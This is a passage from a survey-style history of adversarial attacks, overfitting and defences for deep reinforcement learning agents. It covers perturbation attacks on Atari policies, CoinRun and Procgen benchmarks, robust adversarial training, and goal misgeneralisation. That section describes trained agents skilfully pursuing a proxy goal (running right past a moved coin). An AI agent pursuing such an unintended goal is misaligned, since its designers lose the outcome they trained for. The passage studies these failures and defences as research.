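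A month later, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, measured how much attacks reduced the scores of trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three algorithms: DQN and two that train a policy directly, TRPO and A3C. FGSM requires a correct label, but Atari games have no labelled correct moves, so they treated the trained policy's top-ranked action as correct. For DQN, they also had to convert the estimated returns into probabilities to calculate the attack, because DQN always takes the action with the highest estimate, and a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is almost always zero.

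With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN most of all. Attacks computed using a different policy, or even one trained with a different algorithm, did less damage but still lowered scores in most games.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues point out that the altered frames become identical to the originals when saved in that format. The attack is therefore impossible to see, but the attacker must be able to change the policy's input after the camera or game has produced its image, because rounding would erase the change in an image file. Huang and colleagues also tried putting the same total change into fewer pixels. Four 84-by-84 frames contain 28,224 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the attacker can turn about 28 of them from black to white. This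 version did the most harm. In one Pong frame, the altered pixels formed a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

These experiments altered every frame. That made them a direct copy of the attack on classifiers, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected. In a game, most frames hardly matter. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. An attacker who can choose whether to act at each of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible schedules, about $10^{90}$ for a run of 300 steps, so they replaced the full search with a simple rule. The attacker strikes only when

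$$\max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a) \ge \beta,$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.02, the difference is 0.88 and the moment is probably critical. If the actions are almost equally likely, the attacker waits. When it does strike, it aims for the action the policy ranks lowest.

Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C agents at selected steps in five Atari games, with pixel changes below 0.007. Attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently tested attacks on selected frames in Pong and found that they worked best when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high.

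Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker could steer an agent to a chosen state, which has no equivalent in attacks on classifiers. Their program sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, used a model that predicted future video frames to estimate where each would lead, and repeatedly refined the 400 that came closest to the target. It then altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first action of the plan, and planned again from the new state. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that a random series of moves could reach, so the experiment does not show that attackers could bring about whatever outcome they chose.

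*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) reviewed the attacks that followed. Pattanaik and colleagues designed a loss for attacking RL agents, and it did more damage than FGSM on two simple control tasks. Tretschk and colleagues trained a network to alter Pong frames so that the agent pursued a different reward. Most of the attacks took place in simulation, but Clark and colleagues used artificial ultrasonic pings to mislead the collision sensor of a navigating robot. Behzadan and Munir had also trained a rival vehicle to cause collisions through its own driving, an early example of an attack carried out by an opponent.

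### What classifiers had that agents lacked

The experiments of 2017 settled whether deep policies shared the weakness of classifiers. They also show why it was easier to work on classifiers.

Researchers who attacked classifiers used shared datasets, so anyone could compare the error rate from a new attack on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with earlier ones. RL researchers had shared Atari games too, but the early attack papers did not use them in the same way. Three groups attacked a DQN playing Pong, but their results cannot be compared directly. Behzadan and Munir wrote their own version of the game with a modest computer opponent, while Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used two different software packages and different attack methods. The 2018 review found a similar problem in the wider literature, which had no consistent measures of success.

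Attacks on classifiers also took little computing time from start to finish. FGSM takes about as much computation for a policy as for a classifier of similar size, but the researcher first needs a trained agent worth attacking. Behzadan and Munir needed about 16 hours on a rented machine to train a DQN that won 51% of its points, and two weeks for one that won more than 80%. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each pairing of game and algorithm, 60 in all, because runs that differed only in their random starting weights could produce policies that performed very differently. In some pairings, only one of the five was good enough to use.

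The usual threat model for a classifier is $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. This limit gave researchers a common target, though it is a crude measure of what a person would notice. Huang and colleagues applied it to agents, along with two limits on the change to the image as a whole. Lin and colleagues showed that for an agent, the number and timing of the attacks matter just as much, and these limits cover neither.

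The explanation that researchers at the time came closest to giving was that RL was less widely deployed than supervised learning. Lin and colleagues noted that companies had quickly adopted deep networks for recognising images and speech, whereas such networks had only recently become central to RL. Mądry and colleagues justified their work by the use of classifiers in face recognition, malware detection and the vision systems of autonomous cars. Someone might profit from defeating a malware detector but not from making a DQN lose at Pong, so papers on RL had to rely on possible future harms, such as paint on a road that confuses a self-driving car or drones that an attacker steers into collisions.

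Wider deployment of supervised learning is a plausible explanation for the growth of robustness research, but a weak one for its beginnings. Szegedy and colleagues were investigating how neural networks represent images, and presented their finding as a puzzle about generalisation more than a security threat. Much of the research that followed used MNIST, although the safety of digit recognition was not an urgent commercial problem. RL also had some practical uses. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 review says that applications in robotics and portfolio management were already deployed, but the attacks it lists are still mostly on games and simulations.

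The effect of deployment is also hard to separate from that of the other advantages, because classifiers had all of them at once. But the deployment explanation, unlike those based on shared datasets and low-compute attacks, predicts that research on the robustness of RL will grow once companies sell products trained with it, even if experiments on agents still take a lot of compute and are hard to compare.

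### Counting the papers

RL researchers noticed the gap. Huang and colleagues wrote in February 2017 that most studies of adversarial examples concerned supervised learning. A month later, Lin and colleagues called the RL case "largely unexplored" and knew of no earlier defences for deep RL agents. In October 2018, Behzadan and Munir still found work on the security of deep RL "sparse and sporadic", while the security of supervised and unsupervised learning had received extensive attention.

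The tables in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* list nine papers on attacks and eight on defences. Two papers appear in both, so there are 15 in total, four of them by the reviewers. The reviewers warned that they might have missed recent work. The tables also omit *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and other research on disturbed dynamics, which the review discusses in its text, so a count of all robustness research in RL would be higher.

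The literature on adversarial examples for classifiers is much larger than the one on RL. In November 2019, the reading list of security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) linked to an unfiltered collection of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The collection had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which introduces a continuation of it. Both totals include papers on RL as well as on classifiers.

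The most systematic early count comes from Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used a map that clusters scientific papers by their citations to one another, and found three clusters with a substantial amount of robustness research.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share on robustness |
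|---|---|---|
| Creating adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden backdoors, with some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

The shares imply about 5,600 relevant papers. The clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Attacks on deep RL agents also began in 2017, so newcomers that year could have worked on either agents or classifiers, and far more chose classifiers. A later start therefore cannot be the whole reason for the gap.

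However, the method could easily have missed RL research. Toner and Acharya first looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword from their list. For robustness, the keywords included "adversarial example", "machine learning security" and "safe exploration", an RL term for avoiding harmful actions while learning. They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it so widely in machine learning. The list also had no terms for robust Markov decision processes or for transferring policies from simulators to real robots. After reading titles and abstracts, they also dropped clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

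These thresholds can hide a small topic inside a large field. Suppose a cluster holds 3,000 papers on deep RL, of which 120 concern robustness, and all 120 contain a keyword. Their share is 4%, so the whole cluster falls below the threshold and none of the 120 are counted. Toner and Acharya warn that work on learning rewards with deep RL could disappear into a general RL cluster in this way. Papers such as that of Huang and colleagues may instead have been counted without being distinguished from papers on classifiers. They cite Szegedy and Goodfellow and use the term "adversarial example", so some of them are probably in the largest cluster with the classifier papers.

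Nobody appears to have counted robustness papers in RL and in supervised learning by a single method. The closest available figure for RL comes from *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, in which Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) set out to categorise all the literature on attacks and defences in RL and found "more than 50 papers". They added that only some of the attacks known from classifiers had been tried on RL. Their count is roughly one RL paper for every hundred of the 5,600 in CSET's robustness clusters. The two figures have different scopes and may overlap, but even if Demontis and colleagues had missed four papers out of five, the ratio would still be more than 20 to one. Neither figure is adjusted for the number of researchers in each field. If far fewer researchers trained agents than classifiers, part of the gap reflects the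 smaller size of RL rather than any special neglect of robustness within it.

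## Testing agents where they were trained, 2017–2022

Besides low deployment, two explanations based on how researchers built and tested agents may account for the gap in paper counts. The "capability first" explanation is that deep RL was so unreliable that researchers had to get agents working at all before asking whether they would keep working in changed conditions. The "no test set" explanation is that researchers scored agents in the same games they were trained on, so the results didn't show failures elsewhere. A series of papers documented both problems from 2017 onward.

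### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In deep RL, it determines the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the algorithm TRPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which a reader would normally take as strong evidence that one method beats another.

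Ten runs allow 126 such splits, so an experimenter who chooses among them can exaggerate the difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a Google researcher, took the result as a warning about what careful selection can produce. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reported that several known codebases did include a search for the best seed, and Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of their runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) found that every deep RL paper it reviewed, including work by the same researchers, used five seeds or fewer.

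The choice of software mattered as much. With the same settings, three public versions of the algorithm TRPO earned average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Network size could also determine whether an agent learned at all. On a hopping robot, the algorithm PPO earned 2,790 with two layers of 64 units and 61 with two layers of 400 and 300 units.

Irpan ran into the same trouble on one of the easiest tasks, balancing a simulated pendulum. After he had fixed all his bugs, three of ten runs still failed, and he said that a 30% failure rate "counts as working". He would have been confident that supervised learning code failing that often had a bug, but with RL he could not tell a bug from bad settings or bad luck.

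At that failure rate, a team that trains five agents has a 17% chance of seeing no failures and a 47% chance of seeing at least two. If the team reports only its best three runs, readers have an 84% chance of seeing no failures.

This noise hinders research on defences more than research on attacks. Researchers can test an attack by running one trained policy with and without altered observations, so the training seed is the same in both cases. Testing a defence such as adversarial training requires training a new agent, and the defence's effect must then be distinguished from the variation between seeds. The 2018 review by Behzadan and Munir listed eight papers on defences and nine on attacks, which suggests that noise was not the main thing holding robustness research back, since defences would then have been much rarer than attacks. However, many of the defence papers may have used too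 few runs to show much.

Unreliability may also have held back robustness research indirectly, by keeping RL out of products. When Irpan looked for practical uses of deep RL in early 2018, the best he could find were two Google projects, one to cut power use in data centres and one to design neural networks automatically. He thought the most likely reason was that deep RL was not robust enough for wide use. If he was right, the capability-first and deployment explanations are partly the same, because companies had little reason to deploy a method that failed in three runs out of ten, which left few deployed systems for anyone to attack.

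### Atari without surprises

Irpan also repeated a joke that deep RL was the only area of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". Atari games were the most prominent case of this. Researchers ran them through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that hundreds of papers had used by the time Machado, Bellemare and colleagues examined it in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). The original console had no source of randomness. Each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same outcome, so a program could score well by memorising moves.

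Some of them had written a program, the Brute, to do that. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To catch such programs, Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions". At each step, the game ignores the agent's new choice $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous action:

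$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

With $\varsigma = 0.25$, a memorised sequence of ten moves, each different from the last, runs as planned only 6% of the time. The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in the game Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The score of DQN, which reacts to the screen, changed from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Later work adopted the method, including *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019).

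Sticky actions test the robustness of the action channel in a small way, but they don't serve as a test set, because the agent still plays the game it trained on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) generated small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, with a maximum reward of 2.1 per maze, and kept some mazes for testing. The agents reached 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes of the simplest type, the best image-processing networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

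They then tested whether added randomness could expose the agents that had memorised their mazes, but with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, those agents still scored highly on the training mazes. A repeated move puts an agent one square off its path in a maze it knows well, and the network can usually still choose good moves from there. The method that exposed the Brute therefore does not detect the kind of overfitting that neural networks show. They also flipped the value of each object in the training mazes at random, so that there was nothing general to learn, and the agents still earned close to the maximum reward on 1,000 such mazes.

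Simple simulators also make overfitting easy to overlook. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of starting positions an agent trained on. About ten were enough to avoid overfitting on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, but agents still overfit with 100 on a throwing task with five possible target boxes. When they replaced the simulated scenes with real images, which an agent had to uncover piece by piece and identify, a gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 images.

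The test set was missing partly because of how RL is usually formulated. An agent keeps learning for as long as it acts, so there is no separate test phase. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score of the last training episodes, because this rewards steady improvement. They also urged researchers to tune their settings on one group of games and report results on another, as the creators of the Atari package had done in 2013. Later papers had followed that practice inconsistently, and some had tuned settings separately for each game.

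### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, December 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that gave RL the kind of test set image classification had long had. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others.

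They trained agents with two networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. The smaller network has the three-layer design used for DQN, and the larger has a deeper design called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the training sets.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
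|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The smaller network gets its highest training score when it trains on 100 levels, but that version does worst on new levels. Anyone choosing between these agents without a test set would have picked the one that generalizes worst.

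Cobbe and colleagues also offered evidence of how the lack of a test set affects research. Supervised learning has standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or randomly masking parts of the input. RL researchers seldom used them, presumably because narrowing the gap between training and test scores brings no visible benefit when agents are tested where they were trained. These techniques improved test scores on CoinRun, and making the agent occasionally take random actions during training improved them even more.

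A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It is a set of 16 such games, including CoinRun, designed to match the variety of Atari. Agents overfitted in almost all of the games when they had few training levels, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, much as in an Atari game, and moved on only after solving each one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, so the training curves gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

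Training an agent on one game at the standard difficulty took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so training on all 16 games took about 384 hours. An easier setting, with 200 training levels instead of 500, cut the total to about 48 hours. By the time of *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it was common practice to train on 200 levels and test on the full range.

These benchmarks test something narrower than robustness to distribution shift, because the same program generates the training and test levels, so both come from one distribution. A good Procgen score therefore corresponds to good ordinary test accuracy in supervised learning. Classifiers had long achieved that when Szegedy and colleagues found that they were not robust.

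### Competent agents with the wrong goal

CoinRun itself had a blind spot of this kind. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training and test level, so an agent would solve nearly all of them whether it had learned to reach the coin or to run right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place and tested them with it at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

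The return doesn't distinguish these cases. In a 2023 repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. An agent that always headed for the coin but died in 41% of levels would have scored the same. The first agent needs training levels with the coin in different places, while the second needs practice at jumping. Comparing the agent with a simple baseline is more informative than looking at its score alone. A baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent's small lead could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Watching the trained agent play settled the question, because it moved right past the coin.

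Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out what their agents had learned instead. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the same goal.

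They also proposed a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes. One model, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, gives the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and another, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, gives its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

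They applied this test to two policies in a small grid. One walked to where the goal used to be, and the other got stuck when its starting point changed. The test gave the first policy a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed and the second about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in games like CoinRun researchers still have to rely on baselines, altered levels and watching the agent play.

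One objection is that the agents made no mistake. If the coin is always at the right during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the goal the designer intended. The objection is strongest for a maze experiment in which agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which was a mistake only because the designer intended otherwise.

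The objection is weaker where training did contain the relevant information. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them for being caught by monsters, which shields protected them from. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In longer runs, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, so the data did distinguish the two goals, but not strongly enough to shape what they learned. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had also trained with no monsters around, and they behaved correctly.

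More varied training helped in CoinRun too, where putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In the maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the cheese's location until it could appear across quite a large area. Designers also need to know which feature to vary. Procgen's CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and appearance, but the coin was always by the right-hand wall.

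Shah and colleagues describe a case where competence made the failure worse. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, even though it could observe the repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, while skilfully pursuing the wrong goal led to a large negative total. The score hints at the failure only because this environment penalises the wrong goal, whereas CoinRun does not penalise an agent for running past the coin.

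This line of work is one case where RL research added something to the study of robustness that supervised learning had not. Classifiers also rely on features that happened to fit their training data, as when one identifies a cow by the grass around it. But Langosco and colleagues note that a classifier's skills are hard to separate from its goal, whereas an agent can be seen to navigate well even when it goes to the wrong place.

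### Testing the two explanations

Research on the robustness of deep RL began before agents were reliable, so capability did not have to come first. The first attacks on deep policies appeared in January 2017, eight months before Henderson and colleagues showed how unstable the training was. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues published their maze study two months after Irpan's essay. Capability may still explain how much research was done, since a group that needs weeks to get an agent running has less time to test it. Irpan had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks and needed six. Classifiers were much further along when Szegedy and colleagues attacked them in 2013.

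The explanation that RL lacked test sets fits the timing better, at least for generalisation. Procgen came out in December 2019 and became the basis of a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The organisers added four unreleased games for the final evaluation. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) calls the lack of any need to generalise in Atari "a significant flaw". The goal misgeneralisation experiments, which adapted Procgen's games, came out 17 months after Procgen's release. Langosco and colleagues wrote that generalisation in RL had historically received little attention but that many recent works addressed it. These examples suggest growing interest, but they are not a count of papers, and RL as a whole was growing over the same years.

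It is also hard to tell how much the benchmarks increased interest in overfitting, because they were partly a result of that interest. The overfitting studies of 2018 came before CoinRun and used tests built for those studies. The idea of a separate test set was years older than any widely used benchmark. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal for shared data with separate training and test runs, and a 2011 proposal to train and test agents in different environments. By 2019, however, researchers could download a varied set of games with a fixed protocol and run it with a manageable amount of computing.

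The lack of separate test levels can explain slow progress on distribution shift, but something else must explain the small number of papers on adversarial attacks, because researchers can study attacks without such levels. Huang and colleagues attacked agents in the same games the agents had trained on, and the failures were obvious.

### Faults that remain

The gap between training and test performance has persisted despite researchers' attention. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports significant differences between training and test scores in every Procgen game for leading algorithms such as PPO. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes overfitting as "not commonly scrutinized" in RL, though increasingly discussed, and notes that researchers had applied only a few of the many remedies from supervised learning.

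Determinism was the easiest to fix of the faults that Machado and colleagues found in Atari testing. By 2022, sticky actions were part of Atari 100K, a benchmark that limits agents to about two hours of play per game. But the benchmark is meant to measure how quickly agents learn, not whether they cope with anything new.

Using too few seeds is still a concern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, cites Henderson and colleagues and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". The warning suggests that newcomers are still expected to make this mistake, but it does not show how common the mistake is in current papers.

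Researchers also still test agents in one-off environments of their own, the practice that Gu and colleagues criticised in 2025 and that the recent robustness libraries are meant to replace. They still read too much into the return as well. To find out whether the RoAd-RL driver whose score did not change was robust or ignored the road, researchers would need a check like the one Langosco and colleagues made when they moved the coin. For example, they could change the traffic and see whether the driver reacts.

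## Defending decisions made in sequence, 2017–2026

A defence for an agent has to protect a whole sequence of decisions, rather than one label at a time as in a classifier. If that is much harder, it could explain why fewer researchers took it up. Until recently they also had no common tests for their defences, which may have put some of them off and made it hard to build on earlier results. Work on defending deep policies began in 2017, the same year as the first attacks on them, and provides evidence on both explanations.

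### Small failure rates over long runs

Suppose a robot needs 50 steps to cross a ledge and has a 1% chance of falling at each one. Its chance of getting across is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If an attacker raises the chance of falling to 3% per step, the chance of getting across drops to $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%. A classifier whose error rate rose from 1% to 3% would still label 97% of its images correctly. To cross the ledge 97% of the time, the robot's chance of falling could be no more than about 0.06% per step.

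This calculation assumes that every slip causes a fall. If the robot could catch itself half of the time, a 3% slip rate would mean a 1.5% chance of falling, and it would get across 47% of the time. Ross and colleagues had found the same dependence on recovery in imitation learning. But an attacker can choose which steps to attack. Lin and colleagues did as much damage in Atari games by attacking only a quarter of the steps as by attacking all of them. An attacker would naturally pick the steps from which the agent cannot recover, so a defence that works on most steps may protect few complete runs.

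### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Lerrel Pinto and colleagues presented one of the first defences for deep policies in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). They wanted policies trained in a simulator to keep working when masses or friction differed from the simulated values. Listing everything that might differ is impractical, so they treated all such differences as unknown forces on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra push against the direction of motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns which pushes do the most harm. The two agents play a game with the objective

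$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the policy of the main agent, $\nu$ is the policy of the adversary, and $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ are their actions at step $t$. Whatever reward the main agent receives, the adversary receives its negative.

The program trains the main agent for a number of rounds while holding the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary while holding the main agent fixed, and repeats the cycle. The adversary has to keep learning because the main agent could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes. Morimoto and Doya's version of this game used a term in the reward to discourage hard pushes. Pinto and colleagues instead set a maximum force and chose where the adversary could apply it, such as the foot of a hopping robot or the centre of a pendulum.

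They trained 50 policies per task with this method and 50 with the standard algorithm TRPO, each from a different random seed. The RARL policies earned more reward in most combinations of changed torso mass and friction, and also earned more on average when nothing had changed. On the hopping robot, the best policy from each method did about equally well in the original conditions (3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for TRPO), so the higher average there came from fewer bad training runs, which is a useful gain in reliability but not in robustness. In another test, Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL did better here too, but its policies had an advantage because they had trained against the same kind of adversary.

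The designer has to choose the adversary's maximum force, and a poor choice can ruin the training. If the adversary can knock the robot over every time, the robot never earns a reward to learn from. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that the RARL variants it tested drove unsafely and inefficiently, probably because the adversary had become too strong for the driver to recover. The paper got better results than ordinary training by giving the adversary an additional, partly cooperative reward and using a training method that averages over past strategies.

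A single limit on attack strength may be wrong whatever its value. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, an attacker can hide nearly everything from the agent and it will still find its way. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If the agent has no other route, the attack must be weak there. Classifiers don't have this difficulty, because one limit on pixel changes leaves every image recognisable.

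Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the attack at every step. They require it to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between normal and worst-case returns within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha \, (Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

Each $Q$ is the highest return an agent could still earn from its current state and action if it adapted to the conditions. If $Q$ is 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ means the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 44. In a small grid, standard worst-case planning made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ it reached the goal. In deep RL, a network has to estimate these returns, so the limit on the attack holds only approximately. Even so, agents trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wider range of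 attack strengths than agents trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength, and they still performed well without attacks.

### The state-adversarial decision process

RARL disturbs the robot itself, whereas the attacks of 2017 altered the agent's observations. The first defences against those attacks copied adversarial training from classifiers by adding attacked frames to the agent's experience. In one early attempt, Behzadan and Munir raised a Pong agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

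Zhang, Chen and colleagues, mainly from UCLA and MIT, formalized the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), which defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, an adversary shows the agent another state from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on this false reading, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state.

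For a fixed policy $\pi$, its value under the strongest such adversary satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \right].$$

The adversary picks the reading $\hat{s}$ that leads to the worst mix of actions. Repeated sweeps converge, as they do in ordinary planning, but they only evaluate a policy. Finding a good one is harder because the agent may receive the same reading in several states and must respond the same way in all of them, so a program can no longer choose the best action separately for each state.

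Zhang and colleagues show the effect of attacking an agent's observations with an example of three states and two actions, in which the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. Action 2 is right in the first state, and action 1 is right in the other two. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always chooses correctly earns a return of 100. Under attack the same policy earns 0, because the adversary can always show it a state in which the other action is right. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability earns 50 on average with or without the adversary, since its behaviour doesn't depend on what it sees.

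So the best policy may have to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. There may also be no best policy in the usual sense, meaning one at least as good as every other from every starting state. In the example, an agent that always takes action 1 earns 100 if it starts in the second or third state, even under attack. If it starts in the first state, it stays there and earns nothing. Any policy that sometimes takes action 2 to leave the first state gives up part of the 100 it could earn when starting in the other two. The proof covers only policies without memory.

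### Penalising changes of action

Since they could not compute an optimal policy, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to limit the damage. They proved that the most a policy can lose to the adversary, from any state, is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \times D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause. This suggests keeping $D$ small during training. As a guarantee, though, the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore says nothing useful unless false readings change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The factor is so large because it grows with the square of the effective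 length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$, much as the number of mistakes can in imitation learning.

In practice they add a penalty, or regulariser, to the usual training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s), \, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

For every state in the agent's recent experience, the program searches for the permitted reading that changes the policy's actions most, and adjusts the network to shrink that change. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to reward. The agent has no correct labels, but the penalty doesn't need them because it only compares the policy's actions on the false reading with its actions on the true one.

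The table gives average returns for three simulated robots trained with the algorithm PPO. The first number in each pair is the return without an attack, and the second is the return under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacks on half of training steps | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
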